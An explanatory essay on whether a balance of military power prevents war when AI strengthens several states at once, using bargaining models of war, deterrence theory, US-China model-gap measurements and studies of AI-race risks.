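# Does a Balance of Military Power Keep the Peace When AI Strengthens Several States at Once?

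## Balance of power, deterrence and stability: the basic ideas

The balance of power is an old idea in international relations. Its supporters argue that states leave each other alone when none of them is strong enough to expect to defeat the rest. Rivals who keep arming to stay level may therefore keep the peace, since neither can hope to win a war without unacceptable losses. AI complicates this argument because several states could use it to strengthen their forces at the same time and stay roughly level, while those forces change so quickly or invisibly that nobody trusts the balance any more. The debate over whether the argument still holds uses concepts that political scientists and nuclear strategists mostly developed before anyone applied them to AI.

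### Balance, parity and preponderance

"Balance of power" means both a distribution of military strength in which no state can expect to defeat the others and the policy of maintaining that distribution. Campbell and Burns, in *Balance of Power*, blame much of the phrase's vagueness on writers who mix the two meanings, describing a balance as the state toward which international life always tends while also urging statesmen to guard it. Some writers use the phrase more loosely, for any distribution of power, even a lopsided one.

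Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2024), an explainer from a group that favours a restrained American foreign policy, distinguishes internal from external balancing. Internal balancing means using a state's own wealth, technology and population to build up its forces. A national military AI programme is an example. External balancing means finding allies and dividing the rival's alliances. Napoleon's enemies relied on coalitions, while the United States and the Soviet Union relied mainly on their own arsenals because no third power was strong enough to shift the balance between them.

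Parity means roughly equal military strength between two rivals, and preponderance means one state's clear superiority over its rivals. A balance does not strictly need parity, because three unequal states can be in balance if the weaker two can together hold off the strongest. Not everyone has seen peace as the purpose of the policy. Campbell and Burns quote Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician, who blamed the balance for "innumerable and fruitless wars". Critics like him thought it preserved liberty rather than peace.

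Strength is also hard to measure. Defense Priorities gives the example of a Correlates of War Project index that combines military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. A lead in AI would barely show up in it, except perhaps through energy use. Formal theorists avoid the problem by measuring relative power as p, the probability that a given state would win a war fought now.

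### Deterrence

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. *What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a RAND study for the US Army, describes two ways to deter an attack. Deterrence by denial means putting enough force in the attacker's path that the attack would probably fail. In practice, it is hard to tell apart from ordinary defence. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to harm the attacker elsewhere, even if the attack succeeds, and nuclear retaliation is the extreme case.

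Deterrence depends on what the potential attacker believes. Mazarr and colleagues examined 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States tried to protect other countries, and studied four situations in depth. They concluded that states seem to attack less often out of opportunism than out of desperation over their security or status. Soviet leaders invaded Afghanistan in 1979 largely because they feared losing a client state, and that fear led them to play down the risks of invading. All of these cases involve American protection of third parties, so the findings may not fully apply to two great powers facing each other directly. Still, they point to a weakness in any purely military account of deterrence. A government compares war with its other options, and if it thinks waiting is worse, it will discount even a credible threat.

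### The bargaining model of war

War destroys things that both sides value, so why don't they estimate what a war would give each of them, split the prize accordingly and skip the fighting? Fearon (1995) made this the central puzzle of *Rationalist Explanations for War* and stated it with a model simple enough to work by hand.

Two states, A and B, divide something worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. Whoever wins, the war causes losses of a for A and b for B, in the same units as the prize. A's expected result from war is p − a, so A prefers any settlement that gives it more than that. B's expected result is 1 − p − b, so B prefers any settlement that leaves A with less than p + b. Every division that gives A a share between p − a and p + b is better for both sides than fighting.

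If p = 0.5 and war costs each side 0.1, A and B each expect 0.4 from war. A will refuse any share below 0.4, and B will refuse to let A have more than 0.6, so both will prefer peace if A's share is between those limits. In Fearon's own example, two players can split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31.

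The width of the range is a + b, which does not depend on p. If A's chance of victory is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the range runs from 0.7 to 0.9 and is as wide as before. A weak state and a strong one can therefore live in peace if the division between them reflects the difference in power. But when p changes, an old division can fall outside the new range. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, based a model of parity on this mismatch between p and the share q that a state already holds.

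The costs a and b are relative to what is at stake. If leaders come to believe that the winner of a war over AI would dominate for good, a and b fall, because the same damage is weighed against a larger prize. A fall from 0.1 to 0.02 shrinks the range to between 0.48 and 0.52, and small errors of judgement start to matter. In the model, deterrence by denial lowers the attacker's chance of victory, and deterrence by punishment raises the attacker's cost.

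Fearon has to assume that p has a true value, even if the two sides estimate it differently, that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the states can divide the prize as finely as they like. He also sets aside irrational leaders and leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. He thinks the second group matters a great deal in practice, so the model covers only some of the causes of war.

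### Three reasons why states may still fight

*Private information, with a reason to bluff.* Each government knows things about its own forces and resolve that its rival does not. Suppose the costs are still 0.1 each, and A puts its own chance of victory at 0.7 because it has a weapon B has never seen, while B puts A's chance at 0.4. A holds out for more than 0.6 and B will concede less than 0.5, so no settlement satisfies both. This happens whenever the gap between the two estimates exceeds the combined costs, a + b. A could tell B about the weapon, but a weak state would make the same claim to get a better deal, so B has good reason to doubt it. Demonstrating the weapon might teach B how to counter it. Fearon attributes war in this case to whatever prevents the information from being conveyed, rather than to ignorance itself.

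*Commitment problems.* No authority above states enforces their agreements. A commitment problem is a state's inability to bind itself not to use its strength in the future, and it can prevent a bargain even when both sides know everything about each other. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise. The problem can also develop slowly, as one side grows stronger. The rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its advantage later, so the declining state may prefer a preventive attack, which is one made now because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon adds that the declining state may fight even if it doesn't fear being attacked, because of the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival has grown.

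*Goods that cannot be divided.* If the disputed good cannot be divided, there may be no settlement inside the bargaining range. Before the Franco-Prussian War, France and Prussia quarrelled over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which two princes could not easily share. Fearon finds this the least convincing of the three explanations, because states can usually add money or other issues to the deal, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska, or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have reportedly done with construction contracts. When leaders really cannot divide something, the obstacle is usually domestic politics.

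The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the same list to AI. It likewise gives little weight to indivisible goods, and it treats commitment problems as the main danger.

### Crisis stability, arms-race stability and the security dilemma

To put numbers on the gunslinger problem, suppose A wins with probability 0.55 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does, and the costs are still 0.1 each. A will now attack unless a settlement gives it more than 0.45, and B will attack unless A gets less than 0.55. The range of peaceful settlements has halved, although the two sides are still equally strong. If A's chance is instead 0.65 when it strikes first and 0.35 when it strikes second, A needs more than 0.55 and B will attack unless A gets less than 0.45, so no settlement can prevent war. The range disappears when the advantage of striking first exceeds the two sides' combined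 costs, a + b.

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a confrontation. When it fails, a state may attack preemptively because it believes the other side is about to strike. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have ever eliminated the range of settlements both sides prefer to war. European leaders in 1914 held strong views about the value of moving first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other problems worse by leaving less room for agreement.

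Arms-race stability is the peacetime counterpart of crisis stability and exists when neither side gains by a rapid build-up. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, argues that the two are one phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears a nuclear first strike can fire first within minutes or days, put its forces on alert within hours or days, move existing missiles within months, or build new ones over several years. Nikita Khrushchev, for example, decided to send missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he had learned that the Americans had examined a first-strike plan the previous summer. Acton defines both terms only for nuclear weapons, but he counts conventional weapons that could destroy a nuclear arsenal among the causes of instability. AI-enabled weapons could plausibly have the same effect.

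Cold War strategists tied stability to mutual vulnerability, in which each side has a second-strike capability, meaning it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. The essay *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* shows that this idea was in tension with the rest of their thinking. Thomas Schelling, the economist most closely associated with stability, also advised President Kennedy during the 1961 crisis over West Berlin to plan any use of nuclear weapons as a bargaining signal to Moscow, which implied being ready to launch a demonstration strike on Soviet territory. A stable nuclear relationship is not necessarily a peaceful one, and governments have often wanted to exploit risk as well as reduce it.

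Arms races can start even among states that want only to be safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, describes the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid Germany's trade and seize its colonies. When Germany built a fleet, Britain saw it as a threat. Fearon's caution applies here too, since the security dilemma explains why states arm and grow suspicious but does not by itself explain why they fail to find a bargain that both prefer to war. Explaining that failure also requires something like the information or commitment problems above.

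### How AI adds to military strength

AI can strengthen a state in many ways at once. It can speed up weapons research, raise the output of arms factories, find and exploit flaws in an enemy's computer networks, and sift intelligence faster than human analysts can. It can run drones and other autonomous systems, which put fewer of the state's own soldiers at risk. It can also enlarge the economy that funds all of this. In *AI and International Security*, written for the AI company OpenAI after interviews with senior national security figures, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) expect the broad effects on science and economic strength to matter most, because such effects have often shifted the balance of power more than any single weapon. OpenAI has an interest in AI being important, but the historical pattern they cite does not depend on that interest. For example, the marine chronometer,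 a clock that let ships find their longitude, began as an aid to trade and later extended the reach of European navies.

Their main example is submarine detection. American missile submarines deter because they are hard to find. If by 2030 AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster, the following decade would bring roughly a century's worth of advances at the old pace, before the last of twelve planned submarines had made its first deployment. Slow adoption could limit such effects. In the same interviews, Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, says the effect of AI on armed forces depends mostly on how well they absorb it, and he compares an unprepared military to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

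### Level, ratio and speed

When several states advance at once, three things can change. The *level* is how strong each side is in absolute terms, the *ratio* is how strong one side is compared with the other, and the *speed* is how fast strength changes. If both sides multiply their strength by the same factor, the ratio stays the same, and so does the chance of victory, p, if it depends only on the ratio. But the level rises, and so does the speed if growth is faster than before.

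A change in the level of military strength can matter even when the two sides remain equal. Suppose each side has 100 missiles with one warhead apiece, and a warhead always destroys the missile it is aimed at. An attacker must then use its whole force to disarm the other. If every missile carries ten warheads instead, the ratio is still one to one, but ten missiles can destroy a hundred, so both sides have a strong reason to fire first. Acton notes that the 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review recommended cutting the warheads on each American land-based missile for this kind of reason. Added strength can also make both sides safer, for example if they put the same effort into hiding their missiles.

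Speed matters because no two programmes advance at exactly the same pace. Suppose two equal rivals, A and B, double their strength at the same regular interval, and then B's programme stalls for six months while A's continues. Assume, very crudely, that A's chance of victory equals its share of their combined strength, with war costs still at 0.1 each.

| Time to double strength | A's strength relative to B's after the stall | A's chance of victory | Range of settlements |
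|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.04 | 0.51 | 0.41 to 0.61 |
| 1 year | 1.41 | 0.59 | 0.49 to 0.69 |
| 3 months | 4.00 | 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.90 |

In the slow case nobody would notice the delay. With doubling every year, an even split still lies just inside the range, but with doubling every three months, the same six-month stall pushes it far outside, and A now expects more from war than from the existing division. For the reasons Danzig gives, real armies almost certainly do not double in strength every three months just because their AI improves that fast. But a given delay is more dangerous in a faster race, even when both sides intend to stay equal. Powell's model, as he acknowledges, holds the distribution of power fixed, so it can be used to compare one ratio with another but not to study the effect of speed.

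## The case that balanced military competition prevents war

Defenders of the balance of power claim that evenly matched rivals, even if they distrust each other, have little to gain by attacking and will work hard to keep it that way. Hans Morgenthau, whose *Politics Among Nations* (1948) became a standard text on the subject, called the balance "a necessary outgrowth of power politics" (quoted in Little, *Hans J. Morgenthau's Politics Among Nations*, 2014). On this view, states that compete for power end up checking one another even if no government sets out to create a balance.

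### From equal strength to restraint

If two rivals are equally strong, each has about an even chance of losing any war it starts, which limits what it dares to demand. In the bargaining model with war costs of 0.1 each, a state with a 0.5 chance of victory can push its rival down to 0.4 of the disputed goods before the rival would rather fight. With a 0.8 chance, it can push the rival down to 0.1.

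This restraint is central to Arnold Wolfers's argument. In a passage that Powell quotes, he suggested that peace may last longer when a balance restrains every nation than when some nations dominate, even if the dominant ones currently seem peaceful. Powell cites Inis Claude for the same point. However, an imbalance leads the stronger state to demand more while also making the weaker state more willing to give in to any particular demand. The case for balance assumes that the bigger demands matter more, and Powell built his model to test this.

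Quincy Wright thought equality mattered most when there were only two states. He expected great instability between them unless they were very nearly equal or their frontiers were far apart or hard to cross. The Pacific separates the United States and China, so by Wright's reasoning neither needs exact equality to feel safe from invasion. The ocean gives much less protection to Taiwan, which lies close to China, and none against cyberattacks.

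### How competition restores a lost balance

Military equality would offer little reassurance if it could easily disappear. Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gives the best-known explanation of why it tends to return. States have no world government to protect them, so those that want to survive must protect themselves. When one pulls ahead, the others build up their own forces or join together against it. They do this out of self-interest, even if none of them cares about preserving the balance.

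The Cold War was mostly a contest of build-ups. According to Defense Priorities, the Soviet Union could field more troops in Europe, and the United States made up for this with technology, above all nuclear weapons. When the Soviet nuclear arsenal neared the American one in size in the 1970s, the United States spent more on research to keep a lead in quality. Rivals can evidently balance each other with different kinds of strength, so a country that is behind in AI might compensate with more missiles, ships or factories.

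Before 1945, states relied more on alliances to balance power. The Habsburgs, Bourbon France, Napoleonic France and, twice, Germany tried to dominate Europe, and coalitions eventually defeated them all. Britain repeatedly joined the weaker side, a role that Morgenthau called "the holder of the balance". Because these coalitions won by fighting, their record is good evidence that balancing stops one state from ruling the rest, but much weaker evidence that it prevents war. According to an essay in the Virginia Quarterly Review, some Americans before the First World War held the more modest view that the balance had limited the consequences of wars, though it had not always prevented them.

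Some supporters of the balance think peace is safer with more states, because more coalitions can then block an aggressor. Among three equally strong states, only the other two together outweigh an aggressor. Among five, eleven possible coalitions do, since any two, three or four of the remaining states are enough. The states also have to be fairly equal in strength. If one of the five is three times as strong as each of the others, only all four together outweigh it, and a single defection leaves them no stronger than the aggressor. Even these counts overstate the protection, because they include every coalition that could form, and each member would prefer to let the others do the fighting.

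Mearsheimer (1990) preferred two great powers to several in *Back to the Future*. Two powers form only one pair that can go to war, while five form ten. He also argued that with two powers, imbalances are fewer and easier to correct, and governments are less likely to misjudge each other's strength and resolve. He disagreed with the coalition argument about the best number of powers, but still thought equality among them made peace more likely.

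AI currently looks much more like Mearsheimer's world of two powers. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%. GPUs are the chips that train and run AI models. All other countries combined, including China, had about a third as much as the United States, so no coalition could have balanced American computing power by pooling its chips. China has to balance by other means, such as making better use of fewer chips or building other kinds of military strength.

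### Why a lead in AI may be hard to keep

According to this argument, the military gains that AI brings to each side largely cancel out, so war is no more tempting than before. This is true only if the rivals advance at roughly the same pace, and there are good reasons to expect a follower in AI to stay fairly close to the leader.

The main one is that knowledge leaks. Researchers publish their methods, which rivals can read for free. They also change employers and countries. Segal estimates that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States through channels such as espionage, returning researchers, smuggled computing power and distillation.

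Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 bilingual training examples for Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They could reuse those examples without going back to OpenAI. One US official said Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

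Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, spread capability further. Since some of the strongest are Chinese, they probably do more to help third countries and China's own developers than to pass American secrets to Beijing. They also help the US government, whose AI evaluators tested two Chinese models by downloading them and running them on their own servers.

State programmes add deliberate effort to this leakage. AsiaOne reports that Chinese government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, although they do not specifically tell companies to copy American models. Catching up also seems to cost much less than leading. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures exclude state money, which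 probably matters more in China, but the American lead is fairly small given 23 times as much private investment.

The leader also competes, however. OpenAI and Anthropic have made their models harder to distil, and a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because of the safeguards against distillation. Its rival Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months, but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The Shanghai researchers had warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Balance-of-power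 theory correctly predicts that China will try to catch up, but competition restores equality only if catching up is easier than pulling away.

### The measured gap between American and Chinese models

Evaluators usually express the gap between American and Chinese models as the time between the release of an American model and the release of a Chinese model that matches it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has done this for models since 2023. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. It examined V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek (CAISI, 2026), and then published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. The blogger thezvi made an independent estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in *On Kimi K3*.

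| Source | Models compared with the American frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months overall, about 4 in cyber skills |
| thezvi | Kimi K3, July 2026 | At least 4 months, most likely about 6 |

The gap seems to have shrunk during the first half of 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which put leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind in cyber skills, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The trend may since have reversed. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the American restrictions could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

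All these figures depend heavily on which tests are used. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models about two months old, but CAISI, which included private tests, found that it matched one eight months old. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private software test, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, so the private result is probably the better guide.

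A gap of eight months can also hide a large difference in ability. CAISI rated GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points and V4 Pro at 800, on a scale where 400 points mean ten times better odds of solving a task. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about fourteen times better odds, so if V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it about 93% of the time. Similarly, thezvi writes that Kimi K3 is fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, but "the months are denser now".

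Some military tasks are all or nothing, so a few months' lead in AI could matter a great deal until the other side catches up. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a remaining gap in cyber skills. Kimi K3 was asked to turn each of 41 known software flaws into a working attack. It never achieved the most serious result, which is running any code the attacker likes on the target machine, while the most cyber-capable models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

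### Equal models are not equal forces

Even if the gap between models closed completely, the American and Chinese armed forces would not become equal, partly because the two countries have different amounts of computing power. On Segal's figures, the United States could run about five times as many copies of the same model as China if both used the same fraction of their chips. Pruet and colleagues add that models can complete some tasks only when they have enough computing power to reason for longer, so two states with the same model could get quite different results from it.

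Armed forces also have to learn how to use AI, as Danzig points out. Pruet and colleagues compare the present with the early days of electricity, when factory owners simply replaced their central power source with electric power. Likewise, an army that only adds AI to its existing routines could gain much less from the same model than a rival that reorganises around it.

Much less is publicly known about how militaries use AI models than about the models. Segal reports that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude to support operations in Iran, even as the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. "Support" could mean anything from summarising documents to helping choose targets, so the report is little evidence of fighting strength. Segal also describes China's policy of military-civil fusion, developed over the past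 decade, which speeds the flow of AI and other civilian technology to the armed forces. The policy is evidence of Beijing's aims, but we can't tell from it how well Chinese units use the technology.

The claim that AI leaves the military ratio unchanged is still mostly an assumption. It has some basis, because the military balance does not depend on AI alone. India's World reports that Mearsheimer now ranks the United States first among three great powers, with China a close second and Russia the weakest. China also installs nine times as many industrial robots as the United States, according to The Next Web, which could help it build weapons in large numbers.

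### The long peace since 1945

The main historical evidence that a balance of power prevents war is the absence of a general war between great powers since 1945, which the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the "Long Peace". American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, so the claim depends partly on not counting China as a great power then. Mearsheimer attributed the peace in Europe to there being only two dominant powers, their rough military equality, and each side's large nuclear arsenal. All three conditions were present for most of the Cold War, so it is impossible to tell from that period alone which of them mattered.

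The years since the Cold War provide limited evidence. Mearsheimer predicted in 1990 that Europe's next 45 years would be substantially more violent than the previous 45. The wars in Yugoslavia and Ukraine fit that prediction, but the great powers did not fight one another, even in the years after the Soviet collapse when the United States had no equal. Equal power may make peace between great powers more likely, but this period suggests that they can avoid war without it.

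People who favour American primacy credit US dominance, not balance, with keeping order. Their explanation fits the 1990s better than the 1970s, when the Soviet Union was a serious military match. Trade is another possible explanation, since war between trading partners destroys business that both value. But the United States and the Soviet Union traded very little, and Europe's powers traded heavily before they went to war in 1914. Trade probably explains more about peace within Western Europe, and perhaps between the United States and China in recent decades.

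Nuclear weapons are the explanation that best fits the whole period. In Fearon's terms, they raise the cost of war so much that almost any settlement is better than fighting. According to Defense Priorities, most deterrence theorists think the conventional balance matters less once both sides have nuclear forces that can survive an attack. But governments kept competing for conventional advantages, partly because they doubted that a state would risk its own destruction over a limited attack.

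Chance could also account for some of the peace. If great-power wars broke out at random, once every forty years on average, about one eighty-year period in seven would have none. Pruet and colleagues write that the early Cold War included "harrowing close calls and a great degree of luck", so the same policies might easily have ended in war.

If nuclear weapons were the main reason peace held, equality in AI matters mainly through its effect on those weapons. A state that fell well behind in AI could still be fairly safe from a major attack, as long as enough of its missiles would survive to retaliate. But if two states had both learned how to find and destroy each other's missiles, they could be in serious danger even if they were exactly level in AI.

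## The case that AI makes even balanced competition dangerous

Some scholars think that a race to stay level in AI could itself lead to war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make this case about the United States and China in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They describe a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, and then to superintelligence, which would far exceed people in nearly every field. They also worry about AI escaping human control, but their argument about war doesn't depend on that.

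Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Some governments might even let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several have said they won't, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would hold to such a limit. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions.

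A race would also make the military balance harder to judge. Analysts can count planes and missiles, but they have only imprecise tests of what AI can do. One side might also have broken into the other's networks undetected. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win.

The last danger is that states may fear the balance is about to shift. If each improvement in AI speeds up the next, the result could be what researchers call an intelligence explosion, and one state might gain a decisive advantage before its rivals could respond. In the past, states that feared a rival would gain such an advantage have sometimes started preventive wars.

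Rivals who are equally strong when a crisis begins may still go to war. One may attack because it expects to fall behind soon, because it cannot measure the balance accurately and wrongly thinks it is ahead, or because whichever side strikes first would win.

Rendall and colleagues also argue that AGI could make war less likely by easing conflicts over scarce resources, helping to monitor arms control agreements and correcting some of the misjudgements that lead to war. They conclude that the overall effect is very hard to predict, so they are warning of a serious risk rather than predicting a likely outcome.

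### Would one nuclear power attack another over AI?

Rendall and colleagues have doubts about the most dramatic version of their own argument, in which the United States or China attacks to stop the other's AI programme. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. It is also unclear whether cyberattacks could do enough damage, and bombing data centres would mean going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless.

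The point about science fiction is the weakest of these, because it holds only while leaders remain unconvinced. Rendall and colleagues write that AI coding agents may already show the early stages of an intelligence explosion. The risk of nuclear retaliation is a much better reason for doubt, but not a conclusive one. The United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

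An AI race might also lead to a war over Taiwan. The island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status already raises fears of a war between the United States and China. The race would give both governments one more reason not to back down. Such a war seems more plausible than a sudden attack on an AI company, because it only requires AI to worsen an existing quarrel.

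It is also unclear how far China is racing. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first, and note that Washington has allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China. They fear that American talk of a race could cause a real one.

### Why the argument for racing may defeat itself

Supporters of an American race to superintelligence usually argue that whoever builds it first will dominate everyone else, so the United States must get there before China. This argument assumes that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what else would follow. If Chinese leaders also understand the advantage, an American project must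 look as threatening to them as a Chinese one looks to Washington. They would have good reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project succeeded. The paper calls such an attack preemptive, though the more usual word is preventive.

The attacker might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles rather than nuclear weapons, hoping that the victim would not risk its own cities by escalating. Nuclear powers occasionally fight in this limited way. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, points to May 2025, when Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan during a conflict that lasted only days. But an attack on what both sides regard as the key to future dominance would probably be much harder to contain.

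Katzke and Futerman see only three conditions under which a state could race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals don't realise what superintelligence could do. In that case they are not racing, and the main reason for racing against them disappears.
- It can hide its progress. This would be difficult, because rivals can watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
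- Its rivals think they have a good enough chance of winning the race themselves. This requires a very close race, in which nobody can afford to slow down for safety.

The last condition is a kind of balance. A rival that still hopes to win has less reason to attack, so a close race may be safer than a lopsided one, at least until one state starts to pull away. Espionage may also reduce the risk of war by helping followers stay close to the leader. If China can steal American advances, it can keep up without fighting, whereas perfect American security might leave it with no option but force.

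Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about AI races in which players who had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about how real governments would act, because the players faced none of the destruction a real war would cause.

They describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustrative numbers, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability x expects 10x from holding back and 1 + x from racing, so it should hold back whenever x is more than 1/9.

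That result depends heavily on how much a state gains by winning alone. If winning alone is worth 9 instead of 2, the state must be more than 50% confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If it is worth more than 10, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. People who favour racing presumably think the gain is that large. Katzke and Futerman think it is much smaller, because the winner would first have to avoid a war, then keep control of its AI, and then stop the few people in charge of the AI from taking over the country.

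### Too fast to manage safely

Leaders might fail to keep the peace, even if a peaceful settlement exists, because events move too quickly for them. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues along these lines in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by RAND. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy, military contacts between the two sides, and work on ideas such as mutually assured destruction. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. Brundage is worried about a race that is already fairly even, because he does not expect any country to be far ahead for long. He thinks other states will stay close behind the United States, partly through theft, with computing power as their main limit.

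Brundage also thinks competition encourages people to cut corners. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to test a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He expects armed forces to come under the same pressure, because caution will seem to put them at too great a disadvantage once a rival has automated. That would make accidents and unintended escalation more likely. But his evidence comes from companies, and generals who deploy a faulty weapon may face much worse consequences than a company that releases a faulty chatbot.

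In the same collection, Sarah Kreps draws the opposite conclusion about speed. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when nobody knows what anyone else has, so a faster transition would leave less time for mistakes. Kreps assumes that governments can see roughly how much computing power their rivals use and how well their rivals' models perform. A race for military advantage would give governments strong reasons to hide this information, so her argument works better for open commercial competition than for secret state programmes.

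In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) distinguishes the danger that states have no peaceful option from the danger that they have one but miss it. By "takeoff" he means a period in which AI automates scientific research and technology advances much faster than before. He calls the first danger fundamental instability. One example is an extreme commitment problem, in which one state may soon be too strong for anyone to punish, so a rival may see no better choice than war.

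Cotton-Barratt calls the second danger failure to navigate. Both sides would prefer some possible settlement to war, but they don't reach it because one government holds out for terms it wrongly thinks it can get, or because the settlement is so unfamiliar that nobody trusts it in time. National pride can rule out agreements that limit sovereignty. Leaders' interests may also differ from those of their citizens. A dictator who expects AI to replace the soldiers and officials he depends on has less reason to care whether they support a war. Cotton-Barratt thinks failure to navigate is probably the easier of the two dangers to prevent, since better analysis and early agreements on sharing power could help.

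He gives a rough reason to worry even without a detailed theory. Suppose AI is as likely to multiply the annual risk of nuclear war by ten as to divide it by ten. If the risk today is 1 in 1,000, it becomes either 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, which average about 1 in 200. The average risk rises fivefold even though nobody knows which way the risk will change. The factor of ten is a guess, but the average would rise with any other factor too.

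### Three or more states

When only two states compete, each can be as strong as the other. Among three equally strong states, any two together are twice as strong as the third. A state needs half of all the strength in the system to match its two rivals combined, and three states cannot each have half. The coalitions that protect a state from an aggressor can also form against it, so two governments can destroy a balance just by becoming allies, without building any weapons.

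This does not make war inevitable. Suppose three equally strong states each hold a third of the disputed goods, and two of them consider attacking the other. If their chance of victory equals their share of the combined strength, they win two times in three. They already hold two-thirds of the goods, so they have nothing to gain by fighting. But a two-to-one advantage may give them better odds than that. If their chance of victory is 80% and their combined losses from fighting are worth 10% of the goods, they can expect to end up with the equivalent of 70% of the goods, compared with the 67% they already hold. They would then gain by attacking, provided they can trust each other afterwards.

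With five states, the balance within each of Mearsheimer's ten pairs can shift at a different time. A state may be catching up with one rival while it pulls away from another. Suppose, for illustration, that each pair has a 5% chance in any year of a shift large enough to tempt one side to attack. The yearly chance of at least one such shift rises from 5% with two states to about 40% with five, if the ten pairs are independent. Real pairs are not independent, since a breakthrough in one state changes its position against all four others at once. Many pairs, such as Britain and France today, also have nothing to fight about.

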